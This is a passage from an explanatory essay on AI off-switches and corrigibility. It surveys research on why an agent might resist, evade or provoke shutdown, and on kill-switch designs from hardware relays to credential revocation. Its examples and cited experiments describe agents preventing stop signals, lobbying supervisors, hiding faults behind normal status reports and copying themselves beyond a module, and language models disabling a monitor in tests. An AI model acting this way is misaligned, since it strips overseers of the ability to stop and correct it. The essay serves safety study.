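Nayebi then considers an agent that somebody has altered, so that it may no longer have these values. No program can decide, for every such agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof resembles the one for HaltHarm. For any program *P*, one can build an agent that idles while *P* runs and takes a single forbidden action if *P* finishes. A program that could correctly identify which agents will violate corrigibility would again solve the halting problem. Nayebi extends the result to overseers who use current methods of supervising AI, such as having two AIs debate each other.

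The stop guarantee is unaffected because its proof does not depend on the core's values. It is also much weaker than a guarantee of corrigibility, since shutdown is only one part of corrigibility.

The question is easier to answer if the owner asks only about a limited number of steps. For example, whether an agent breaks a rule in its first 10,000 steps can be determined in a finite time. Nayebi proves that a randomised check can settle such questions in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. An auditor can also verify the result while learning only whether it is "safe" or "unsafe", so the manufacturer doesn't have to reveal the core's weights.

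Such a certificate covers only a short period. If the core makes 20 decisions a second, 10,000 steps take eight minutes and 20 seconds, and an agent that first misbehaves after that still passes. The check also covers only a particular environment, so a core that is safe in a simulated warehouse may not be safe in the real one.

Sampling runs also can't establish that an agent is safe by Nayebi's definition, which requires the chance of a violation within the limit to be exactly zero. An agent that draws a random 100-digit number and misbehaves on only one value would pass any practical number of runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation is below about 0.1% per run. This bound is weaker than a proof but still worth having after every retraining, particularly if the control module is there to deal with what the check misses.

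### What a machine-checked proof takes for granted

Proving the module correct is more manageable, and the best evidence is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The kernel's developers proved, and a computer checked, that the C code does exactly what its specification prescribes. Engineers can therefore reason about the kernel from the specification alone (Heiser, 2026). A program for four codes would be much smaller, so a similar proof looks feasible.

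Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and proved everything else. An automatic tool has since removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, most of which have a counterpart in the robot.

| Assumption in the seL4 proofs | The same assumption about the robot's module |
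|---|---|
| About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors are correct | Any code that sets the relay's pin directly is correct |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in the right state | The module starts correctly after a battery change |
| The hardware works as its model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering | The chip survives the heat of the motors, and nobody has opened the case |
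| No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel | The camera can't write images over the module's program |
| The hardware model includes every channel that could leak secrets (for the confidentiality proof only) | The time the module takes to reject a bad tag reveals nothing about the key |

Good design can remove some of these assumptions. A module with its own processor and memory is not at risk from the camera. The last assumption is harder to remove because the seL4 developers' hardware model leaves out timing channels. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that their efforts to prove the absence of timing leaks depend entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. The secrecy of the keys would then depend partly on what the chip's maker can promise.

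seL4 advises anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, and the developers have followed their own advice. seL4's *Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) concentrated on validating assumptions and improving the checks in unverified code. One of its fixes removed a possible kernel crash during cache maintenance on older Arm processors.

The stop guarantee also includes a time limit, which a proof of correct behaviour doesn't provide. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, note that verification shows that a kernel does what its specification prescribes, but "not necessarily that it does so in time". A 2011 analysis had given a reliable upper limit on how long seL4 could take. By about 2017 nobody could repeat it, because the analysis tool had no maintainer and no trustworthy figures existed for the hardware's speed.

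A new analysis by Sillitoe and colleagues gives a first result of about 21 million processor cycles. A processor running at a billion cycles a second would take 21 milliseconds, during which the robot rolls about three centimetres. On a cheap processor a tenth as fast, the robot would roll 32 centimetres. The analysis still uses placeholder values for instruction times and loop lengths, so the result is only a rough estimate.

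Much of the difficulty comes from the kernel's size, because the analysis had to cover 1.5 million blocks of code once it took account of how each block could be reached. A program that checks one tag and looks up one number should have only a few paths, and an engineer could probably measure or calculate the longest one by hand. This is a good reason to run the module without an operating system, even a verified one.

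Finally, a proof can only show that a program meets its specification. It wouldn't have saved the Global Hawk, whose receiver worked as designed.

### How often would the hardware fail?

No proof can stop a relay from wearing out, so engineers estimate how often that happens. Suppose each stop channel consists of a receiver, a code check and a relay. On average it develops a hidden fault once in 2,400 years, and a technician tests it once a year. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the channel is broken at a random moment is 0.5/2,400, or about 2.1 in 10,000. (These figures are only illustrative.)

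The manufacturer adds a second channel, with its relay in the same wire, so either channel can cut the power. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are broken is 2.1 in 10,000 squared, or about 4 in 100 million.

But some causes, such as a bad batch of relays, a flood, or an error in a shared program, break both channels at once. If 5% of a channel's failures are of this kind, the chance that both are broken is at least 5% of 2.1 in 10,000, or about 1 in 100,000. This is about 240 times the figure for independent channels, and the remaining independent failures add little to it. The last column of the table is for a fleet that needs 100 emergency stops a year.

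| Arrangement | Chance that a stop fails | Average time between failed stops in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 2.1 in 10,000 | 48 years |
| Two channels, fully independent | About 4 in 100 million | About 230,000 years |
| Two channels, 5% common causes | About 1 in 100,000 | About 950 years |

A third channel of the same design would therefore help very little, since the common causes would probably break it too. Buying the second relay from another maker and having a different team write the second program would be better. More frequent tests also help. Testing a single channel monthly instead of yearly brings its figure below 2 in 100,000, nearly as good as adding the second channel.

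All these figures assume that the need for a stop is independent of the state of the channels. That is reasonable for a core that makes mistakes, but not for one that plans around the module. If such a core could learn that a relay had stuck, it could wait until that half-year to do what the supervisor would want to stop. The chance of a failed stop would then be close to 1, even though the relay was as reliable as before.

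Flaws in the module's program raise the same problem. Suppose the program mishandles one message out of 2^64. Random interference would practically never produce that message, so the flaw would have no effect on the measured failure rate. Somebody who studied the program might find the flaw in an afternoon. OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) describes a Linux kernel flaw, discovered by AI bug-finding tools, that lets ordinary users gain full control of the machine on all major versions of the system. Statistics on how often Linux computers crash would not have revealed it.

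Anderson criticised the computer makers of 1972 for much the same mistake. They had assumed that violations would be accidental, so their controls guarded against errors but could not withstand an attack. Anderson was also sceptical of hiring teams to break in as a test, because a failed attempt shows only that that team found nothing.

A proof that covers every possible message, including those only a clever opponent would think of, is much better protection against a core that searches for flaws. The manufacturer should also keep test results and fault reports off any network the core can reach. The remaining risk is that the core finds a way to make one of the five premises false, and relay failure rates can't be used to estimate the probability of that.

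## Would the learning core have a reason to work against the module?

Suppose the warehouse robot's core gives every outcome a score and picks the plan with the highest average. Delivering the night's crates scores 100, and a stop before then scores 0. There is a 10% chance that the supervisor will send a stop code. If the core delivers the crates without interfering, it averages 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it can prevent the stop with an action that lowers the score by 1, such as a short delay, it averages 99, so it prevents the stop.

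This calculation involves no survival instinct. The core would switch itself off if that delivered more crates. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a short version from co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

A module that is hard to tamper with can remove the core's reason to try. If tampering works only once in 20 attempts, an attempt raises the core's average from 90 to 90.5 but also subtracts 1, leaving 89.5, so the core does better by leaving the module alone. But the core may have other ways to avoid a stop. If talking to the supervisor through the loudspeaker cuts the chance of a code from 10% to 2%, and also subtracts 1, the core averages 97.

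None of this applies to a core that plans only routes and grips and never considers such options.

Researchers also disagree about how common the incentive is. Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that agents tend to avoid shutdown because avoiding it is the best policy under most rearrangements of the values an agent might place on outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that facts about most rearrangements are little help in predicting how an agent with one particular set of values will behave, and that feasible technical fixes may remove the threat. The first objection seems right, since manufacturers don't pick goals at random. But the robot's calculation requires only one goal, finishing a job, and people usually give robots that kind of goal.

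### Why a reward for stopping is hard to set

An obvious fix is to give a stop a better score than 0. Besides defining corrigibility, Soares and colleagues list five requirements for the scores of an agent with a shutdown button:

1. The agent has a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
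4. It has a reason to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it does its normal job.

They knew of no design that met all five. Preventing a stop and provoking one are opposite errors, and a change that discourages one encourages the other. Suppose the core can prevent or provoke a stop with certainty, and either action lowers its score by 1.

| Score for a stop | Average if the core just works | If it prevents the stop | If it provokes a stop |
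|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 99 | −1 |
| 80 | 98 | 99 | 79 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 150 | 105 | 99 | 149 |

Just working is the best plan only if a stop scores between 90 and about 101. If interference lowers the score by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 99 and about 100. The range also depends on how much the work is worth. When half the crates fail to arrive and the night's work is worth only 50, a stop that still scores 100 becomes the core's highest-scoring outcome.

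Soares and colleagues prove the general version. If the score for a stop is low enough, the agent will choose an action that makes a press of the button less likely, even if that action lowers its score in other ways. If the score for a stop is too high, the agent will choose actions that make a press more likely. An agent that can't reach its own button might then do something dangerous to get people to press it.

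Penalties for tampering don't solve this either. An agent penalized for deception still gains from misleading its programmers, so it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

### Deferring to people out of uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues change the goal itself. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is, so it can learn from the human's decision to switch it off. In their off-switch game, the robot has an action in mind and can take it at once, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and letting the human decide.

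Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +40 or −60 to the human, who knows which it is. Acting at once averages −10, and switching off gives 0. Deferring to the human averages 20, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot keeps its off switch working because the switch raises its expected score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who makes no mistakes is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible.

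But people make mistakes. If the robot is sure the action is worth +40 and the human wrongly stops it 20% of the time, deferring is worth 32 on average and acting is worth 40, so the robot acts without deferring. Sometimes everyone would want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off.

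Whether a robot defers depends on how its confidence compares with the human's reliability. If the human misjudges good and bad actions 20% of the time each, a robot that thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +40 or −60 averages 10 by deferring, which is still its best choice. Once it is more than about 86% confident that the action is good, it does better by acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a reworked version of the game, in which a robot that is too certain what an irrational human wants has less incentive to allow a shutdown.

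Manufacturers can't make the core as unsure as possible, because it would then need permission for every movement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty lowers the value a robot produces, and lowers it more when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what the human wants, and then decide for itself.

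### When the core is wrong about its goal

Carey (2017) replies in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this kind of deference depends on whether the programmers described the robot's uncertainty correctly. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. One robot in ten has a sign error in its formula, so the formula gives the risky action a value of 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

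One run in 20 combines a faulty robot with a true value of −50. These runs alone lower the average by 2.5. Even if every other run reached the maximum of 2, the average would be 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6, and people would do better not to use the robots.

A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it, because under the faulty formula, shutting down always means giving up something good, and no message from the human can change that.

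Carey then hard-codes the response, so that the robot shuts down on command regardless of its formula's output. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one. Nine robots in ten earn 1 and the tenth earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if Carey adds a path to the risky action that avoids the point where the command works, the faulty robots take it, and the average becomes negative again.

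Testing how well the core understands people may not reveal such errors. In another of Carey's examples, a robot treats a better action and a worse one as the same action, so it predicts the human's choices perfectly but always carries out the worse one. If the better action were shutting down, the robot could ignore every shutdown command and still pass the test.

Carey concludes that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the system's goals or beliefs being free of errors. Carey wants a small, simple module, ideally with verified code, that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere.

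Carey thinks a system very close to the fixed-module design is feasible but doesn't construct one. A relay can provide the override. Giving the core incentives not to work against the module is harder, because those incentives have to hold despite the same errors that make the module necessary.

### Making the core indifferent to a stop

Utility indifference, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, sets the core's score for being stopped equal to the score it would have expected if it had kept working. If the night's work is worth 100, a stop also scores 100, and if missing crates reduce the work's value to 50, the score for a stop falls to 50 too. The core therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a stop.

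Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested a version of this in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory scores 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six rounds, people decide against petrol cars and press a button that changes the score for each petrol car to −2. The agent can give up one car in ten during a round to lobby for the button to be pressed later. When Holtman made lobbying powerful enough, the agent kept the button from being pressed for all 25 rounds.

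The agent stopped lobbying when electric cars were set to score exactly 2 after the button press. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Holtman's safety layer calculates the balance automatically. When the button is pressed, the layer adds the score the agent would have received had the button stayed unpressed, and subtracts the score the agent can expect from then on. With the layer in place, the agent built petrol cars for six rounds and then switched to electric ones, no matter how powerful lobbying was.

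But an indifferent agent plans largely as if the button will never be pressed. Holtman's agent upgraded the petrol line just before the press and never used the upgrade. It also refused to give up even one car to protect equipment it would need only after the press. In the warehouse, a core like this might detect that the module's receiver was failing and not report it, even if reporting took only a second.

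Holtman therefore adds a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it needs to shut down. In the simulation, a large penalty for letting that equipment decline produced the right behaviour.

Holtman's proof that the layer works requires that interfering with the button leave the agent worse off. When interference instead raised production by 1%, the agent pressed the button or disabled it. Carey found the same weakness in a simple form of indifference, where the agent avoids the button if doing so brings even a tiny benefit, though a tiny penalty is enough to prevent this. Holtman's proof also excludes worlds in which a bribe could get the agent to give up the layer. In one simulation, six extra cars were enough.

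To make interference harder, Holtman suggests designing the agent to stop when it no longer receives signed permission messages, which it could fake only by breaking the encryption or stealing the key. This way of addressing the core's motives therefore depends on much the same hardware and secrets as the fixed module.

### Learning as if nobody had intervened

A core can also learn to avoid stops by trial and error, without planning to. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for a trip down a short aisle and 8 for a trip down a longer one. A ladder often stands in the short aisle, so the supervisor halts the robot on half its trips there, and it gets no reward for those trips.

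In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong compared how two standard learning methods respond to such interruptions. Sarsa bases a step's value on what the robot actually does next, including standing still on command. It gives the short aisle a value of 5, so the robot learns to use the long one, where nobody stops it. Q-learning bases a step's value on the best thing the robot could do next, so it still gives the short aisle a value of 10, as if the supervisor had never intervened. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is "safely interruptible" in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

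Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the result needs some limits on how often interruptions happen. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that it requires a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. That assumption was reasonable for the simple learners of 2016, but a core that can read the module's manual includes both itself and the signals in its description of the world.

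Having a robot learn nothing from stops has a drawback, even if the robot is a simple learner. The stops won't teach it to keep away from ladders, so the manufacturer has to teach that separately, for instance by penalizing it for approaching one.

### Refusing to compare long runs with short ones

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown that the problem does not depend on the details of a particular scoring system. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley makes six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning. Two of them are that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that it plans by working backwards from its last decision. Such an agent will prevent its shutdown if it expects to do more good by running on, and will cause its shutdown if it expects to do more good switched off.

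*Revisiting the shutdown problem* asks whether this supports a much stronger claim, that shutting such agents down will be catastrophically difficult. The theorem alone doesn't seem to establish that, because it gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. If preventing a stop gains the core 10 units of value, it has no reason to give up more than 10 to do so.

Thornley proposes to solve this by giving the agent incomplete preferences. The agent prefers more crates to fewer when two runs last equally long, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. This differs from indifference, where one extra crate in either run would make the agent prefer that run. Thornley's agent has no preference between five crates in one hour and twelve in two hours, and still has none if the one-hour run yields six.

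Such an agent compares plans separately for each length of run. Suppose the robot will deliver five crates if the supervisor stops it after one hour, and twelve if it runs for two. Preventing the stop takes as long as delivering one crate, so a plan that includes it would deliver four crates in one hour or eleven in two. The agent rejects that plan because it delivers fewer crates at both lengths, even though it makes the longer run much more likely.

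Hudson objects that this can reduce performance and still falls short of corrigibility. An agent that judges each length separately ignores how likely each one is. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the robot will keep running after a stop code, the agent plans for that case as seriously as for the case where the robot stops.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game. It separates each act into a task and a shutdown instruction, and requires that preferences about one not depend on preferences about the other. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another, so no number of crates could outweigh a working off switch.

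### Scoring the core as if it could refuse

Hudson's own method, which first appeared in 2025 and was part of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts by letting the agent refuse stops. It has three steps:

1. The agent can refuse any stop at no cost, so it would waste effort by preventing one.
2. Each action earns a reward as soon as the agent chooses it. The reward is the score that the action would be expected to bring under the original goal if the agent refused all stops.
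3. The agent earns a small bonus for accepting stops.

The agent considers only its immediate reward, so it gains nothing by surviving to collect later ones. With a bonus of 1, the warehouse robot's scores change as follows.

| Plan | Score under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse stops | 100 | 100 |
| Work and accept stops | 90 | 101 |
| Prevent the stop, then refuse any others | 99 | 99 |
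| Prevent the stop, then accept any others | 99 | 100 |

Under the original goal, the core works but refuses stops, or prevents them if it can't refuse. After the goal is transformed, the core still works but accepts stops. Hudson proves that the core performs just as well under the new goal as long as nobody sends a stop, and that no other corrigible goal leads to better performance. The proofs assume that the agent chooses optimally and that interfering with the stop channel carries at least a small penalty.

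*Corrigibility Transformation* also reports experiments in small simulated grids. In one, agents had to cross a square that sent an authorised stop signal 90% of the time. Hudson trained 64 agents by each method. Of the transformed agents, 89% accepted a stop, close to the signal's 90% rate. Only 6% of the ordinary agents did, and most refused.

The most informative result for the fixed module comes from agents that Hudson hard-coded to accept every stop signal. None of them accepted one in the main version of the test, because 63% prevented the signal and many of the rest never reached the goal. In a variant with fewer obstacles, 80% prevented it. But their early training had included examples of preventing the signal, so the test shows that agents keep this behaviour when it benefits them, but not that they would discover it themselves.

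In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking certain supervised pieces usually triggered a change of goal. Ordinary agents refused the change and picked about eight supervised pieces each. Agents hard-coded to accept the change learned to avoid those pieces, picking an average of 0.3 where supervised fruit was plentiful. The transformed agents accepted the change in 95% to 98% of cases. A warehouse core that learned to avoid supervision, as the hard-coded agents did, would do its riskier work where nobody was watching.

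Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks under a monitor they could disable. The models disabled it in 73% of cases when given an ordinary goal, and in 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. However, that prompt also explicitly told them not to disable the monitor, so the drop may show only that they followed the instruction.

Combining the transformation with a fixed module isn't straightforward, because the transformed scores depend on what would happen if the core refused a stop, and the module makes refusal impossible. A core that kept learning on the real robot would find that "work and refuse stops" averages 90 while preventing the stop averages 99, so it would again have an incentive to prevent the stop. The manufacturer could perhaps train the core in a simulation where refusal works and freeze its predictions before installing it behind the module,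 though nobody seems to have tried this.

### A supervisor who knows when to press

Even a core that accepts every stop can be dangerous if the supervisor doesn't know when to send the code. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can ignore a user's request to end the conversation, but it can also steer the conversation so that the user never asks.

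They define a property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- **Obedience:** the system is certain to shut down when the human asks.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks whenever, on the information available, letting the system continue would be worse on average than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down does no harm on average.

Together these guarantee that using the system does people no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for a stop and an obedient system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution means stopping is harmless.

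The fixed module provides obedience. Caution depends on having a safe state, and a core could undermine caution by making itself so indispensable that nobody would be willing to switch it off. Vigilance depends on the supervisor's information, much of which may come from the core.

Suppose the robot earns 10 on a normal shift. On one shift in 20, something goes wrong. If the supervisor notices and stops the robot, that shift earns nothing; otherwise it loses 200. If the supervisor always notices, the robot earns an average of 9.5 per shift. If the core's status reports look normal on half of the bad shifts, the average falls to 4.5. If they look normal on all of them, it falls to −0.5, and the owner would be better off without the robot even though the module never failed.

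Indifference doesn't fix this. Carey and Everitt discuss an improved version, causal indifference, in which the agent prepares both for being stopped and for continuing, but ignores its own influence on which happens. This gives it a reason to keep its shutdown equipment working, but no reason to keep the human properly informed.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm chooses the most rewarding plan that meets all three conditions. To check vigilance and caution, it has to know what is good for the human, and they concede that a designer who could specify this would have much less need for shutdown instructions. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan. In a warehouse, a simpler start would be a camera and a speed sensor that report to the supervisor without going through the core.

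### Does the module make the core's motives irrelevant?

Arguably, none of these remedies matters if the relay opens every time. The stop guarantee holds whatever the core's goals are, while every remedy requires getting those goals right, and Nayebi's result means that no general test can confirm that they are right.

A strong module also gives the core less reason to attack it. If the core stands to gain 100, has a 10% chance of being stopped, and loses 1 by tampering, then tampering is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. If the module halts the core for the night after a failed attempt, tampering has to succeed more than 90% of the time.

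Soares and colleagues would reply that a core that searches for ways past the module is dangerous even if everyone expects the search to fail. The calculations also cover only attacks on the module. Persuading the supervisor or working out of sight doesn't count as a failed attempt, so it triggers no halt. Carey's faulty robots and Hudson's hard-coded agents both behaved this way, avoiding the stop command instead of disobeying it. The concern extends beyond toy models, since some recent language models have acted to avoid shutdown or retraining in tests, according to research that Hudson cites.

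The answer seems to depend on what the core can do. If it plans only routes and grips, its motives hardly matter, and the manufacturer should focus on the relay. If it can predict what the supervisor will do, the module still controls what happens after a code arrives, but the core's motives affect whether anyone sends one. The module stays the same as cores improve, but more capable cores will probably find more ways to influence that decision.

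For such a core, the module mainly delays the problem. The delay is still valuable if people use it, because each successful stop gives them a chance to find out what the core was doing and retrain it. If the log shows that the core tried to interfere with the module, the owner should take the core out of service until someone can explain the attempt. Closing only the gap it tried to use would leave the reason for the attempt in place.

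## Does the separation hold for an AI that can copy itself or run on many machines?

Designers can often give a machine a reliable off switch if its set of actuators never changes. Holtman gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designers build in an emergency switch and make sure that nothing the car controls can damage the switch or keep people from using it. They can check this because they know everything the car controls. Holtman writes that the problem becomes hard when an agent can build or take over new actuators without limit, as any sufficiently advanced AI with an internet connection can.

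The warehouse robot resembles the car. Suppose the warehouse also uses a purchasing agent, a program in a rented data centre that reorders packing material, emails suppliers, pays invoices and starts helper programs at busy times. It has no motors for a relay to disconnect. It acts through accounts and network connections, and it may gain more of them within days.

Holtman's mathematical model allows for this by defining the agent's actions to include every command it could send to any actuator that might ever exist. A command to an actuator that nobody has built yet has no effect. This works well in a proof, but a manufacturer who wants complete mediation would have to put the module in front of actuators that don't exist when the module leaves the factory.

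### New actuators, successors and the people with the codes

The stop guarantee covers only actuators behind the module. When the purchasing agent gets an account with a new supplier, someone has to route that account through the module, or the agent can use it in ways that no code will stop. The module can refuse every connection that isn't on a list, so that a person has to approve each new one. That helps a great deal, but the agent can use some approved actuators to reach others. With an email account, for example, it can reach anyone willing to act on an email, and no one can list in advance everything those people control.

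A successor, meaning a copy, a new version or a helper agent, may have no module. The core is data that can be in several places at once, while the module is a device in one place. A stop code sent to the original doesn't stop a copy running elsewhere. This can happen by accident, for example if an engineer starts a second copy for a test and forgets to connect it to the module.

Soares and colleagues tried to address this gap by requiring that an agent build only successors that also obey shutdown commands. Holtman notes that the team proved its own designs failed this requirement. Holtman's safety layer meets it in theory, but the layer works through the agent's scores, so it depends on the agent's goals, a dependence the fixed module is supposed to avoid.

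The people who hold the codes are also open to influence, which a better circuit would not prevent. The robot can influence them only through its loudspeaker, but the purchasing agent writes reports and messages all day, and it may become so useful that the warehouse would lose a day's deliveries by stopping it. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, lists a related danger from outside, which a better circuit would not prevent either. Somebody might attack, bribe or blackmail the agent itself, which might then fail to protect its own stop button.

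### A guarded building for the core

The same paper by Holtman contains a detailed plan for physically protecting the computer that runs an advanced agent. The agent manages a car factory and can drive general-purpose robots around it. Its computer holds both the learning system and the safety layer that makes the agent accept correction, so damage to the computer could remove that layer.

Holtman puts the computer in a separate building some distance from the factory. The terminal where authorised people change the agent's goals or order it to shut down is further away, and long cables, mostly underground, connect everything. Inside the building, five metres of nearly empty space surround the computer. Sensors on the computer's surface monitor this space and alert human responders if anything enters. A backup power supply lasts long enough for an orderly shutdown.

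The sensors also report to the agent, whose score includes a penalty for any breach. Suppose the factory earns the agent 100 points per time step, and each later step counts 1% less than the one before. Honest work is then worth 100/0.01 = 10,000 points in total. If the agent could corrupt the computer and report false production figures worth a million points per step, no moderate penalty would deter it. Holtman therefore caps the reward at twice the expected production, here 20,000 points in total, and makes the penalty large enough to cancel that maximum. With a penalty of 20,000, cheating gains at most 10,000 points more than honest work, so the agent benefits from cheating only if it estimates less than a 50% chance of triggering the penalty.

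If the penalty were much larger, the agent would divert all its resources from building cars to guarding the computer against natural disasters and possible attackers, and might endanger people who had no intention of going near it.

Holtman also suggests a decoy button inside the factory, with the same kind of sensors around it. The agent earns a high reward for pressing the button without setting off the sensors, and pressing it shuts the agent down. An agent that found a way past the sensors would gain most by using that method on the decoy first, so people would learn of the flaw while the computer was still intact.

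Holtman concedes that nobody can make the computer absolutely secure against the most motivated attackers. Five metres is a safety factor, as when engineers build a bridge three times as strong as their calculations require. Engineers have to choose such figures partly by judgement.

The penalty also works only if the agent predicts it correctly. In one of Holtman's thought experiments, the agent has no data on robots with pink polka dots entering the building, and wrongly concludes that such a robot has only a 0.027% chance per time step of triggering the penalty. With the figures above, the agent would expect to lose 54 points over ten steps inside and gain up to 10,000, so it would send the robot in. Holtman considers this unlikely, since detecting a robot by radar is much easier than driving a car through traffic, and thinks engineers could estimate the risk by simulation.

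In another of Holtman's examples, which is harder to guard against, the agent speeds up the production line without foreseeing that the change will blow up the factory 20 minutes later. The explosion happens even though nobody has touched the computer and every protection around it has worked.

The alarm is the part of this plan most like a fixed module, because it calls people in regardless of what the agent predicts or wants. But the building protects only one computer, so if the agent's program can also run in a rented data centre, the empty space surrounds only one of its copies.

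### Lasting control or lower risk

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy accepts that a noughts-and-crosses program is completely controllable, but concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The best anyone can hope for in that case is "safer AI", which Yampolskiy considers insufficient because "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humans could go extinct. Yampolskiy also considers shut-off mechanisms temporary at best.

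The philosopher Nick Bostrom classes such mechanisms as capability control, his term for methods that limit what an AI can do. He recommends them only as a supplement to methods that shape the AI's goals.

Holtman takes the view of safety engineers, who combine independent layers that fail in different ways. Each layer lowers the risk, but none eliminates it. If three layers each stop 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets through.

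Even if extinction is all or nothing, barriers can reduce its probability by degrees. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. A set of barriers that cuts the yearly chance to 0.1% cuts the chance over a century to about 10%, which is still not safe but is a worthwhile reduction.

Yampolskiy's argument is stronger if AI keeps getting more capable while the barriers stay the same. Suppose the chance of a failure starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every year. The cumulative chance is then about 3% over the first five years and 72% over ten. Copying also undermines the independence of Holtman's layers, because a core that runs outside the building leaves behind the sensors, the alarm and the backup power supply all at once. Yampolskiy is probably right that a fixed barrier can't be relied on forever, but the barrier is still useful, and its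 limits are a reason to use the early years well. A year later, Yampolskiy co-wrote the proposal for watchdog hardware in every device.

### Where a module could sit in a data centre

In software, several things could serve as "the wire from the battery to the motors". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes possible kill switches at each layer of the technology that AI runs on. For the purchasing agent, four places matter most.

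| Where the stop acts | What it halts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Every request that passes through the interface | The model, tools that it can reach another way, and orders already placed |
| Credentials | Anything that needs the agent's passwords or access tokens, on any machine | The model, and helpers that have credentials of their own |
| Server | All computation on that machine | Copies on other machines, and tasks already handed to other services |
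| Chip | All computation on the chip, once its current licence runs out | Everything until then, and any chip that needs no licence |

A stop at the tool interface most closely matches "hold position". A conventional program holds the email and payment accounts, as the engine in *Parallax* does, and refuses all further requests once it receives the code. The model can keep reasoning, and the operator can study what it tries to do next. However, the interface covers only the tools connected to it.

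Revoking credentials works better against copies. A copy in another country that logs in to the bank as the purchasing agent loses access at the same moment as the original. A helper with its own login would keep its access, so the company should issue every helper's credentials under the parent agent's name and make them expire with the parent's. MuleSoft describes a similar approach in its gateway, which carries an agent's verified identity through every step when agents hand work to one another.

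### MuleSoft's kill switch

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch is a stop of this kind, and according to MuleSoft it also revokes the agent's tokens. The operator can choose a soft stop, which lets current work finish, or a hard stop, which cuts off traffic at once. These resemble category 1 and category 0 stops on a machine. Each stop also adds an entry to a cryptographically chained log, so later changes to the log can be detected.

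Staff can trigger the switch from workplace chat programs such as Slack, which seems reasonable as long as restarting the agent is harder. MuleSoft also promises that a "Restore" command returns the agent to its exact previous state, with no data repairs needed. That promise can hold only for the agent itself, because the command can't undo outside events, such as a supplier shipping 500 boxes in the meantime.

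The product's documentation, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, shows that containment depends heavily on the setup. The documented version blocks an agent's access to "model proxies", programs that relay its requests to a language model. The agent can then no longer reason, but the conventional program around the model may keep running. The block works only on proxies where an administrator has applied the kill-switch policy, and only on gateways that the customer runs itself. A second policy flags suspicious behaviour, but if it has no rules, it detects nothing and lets every request through.

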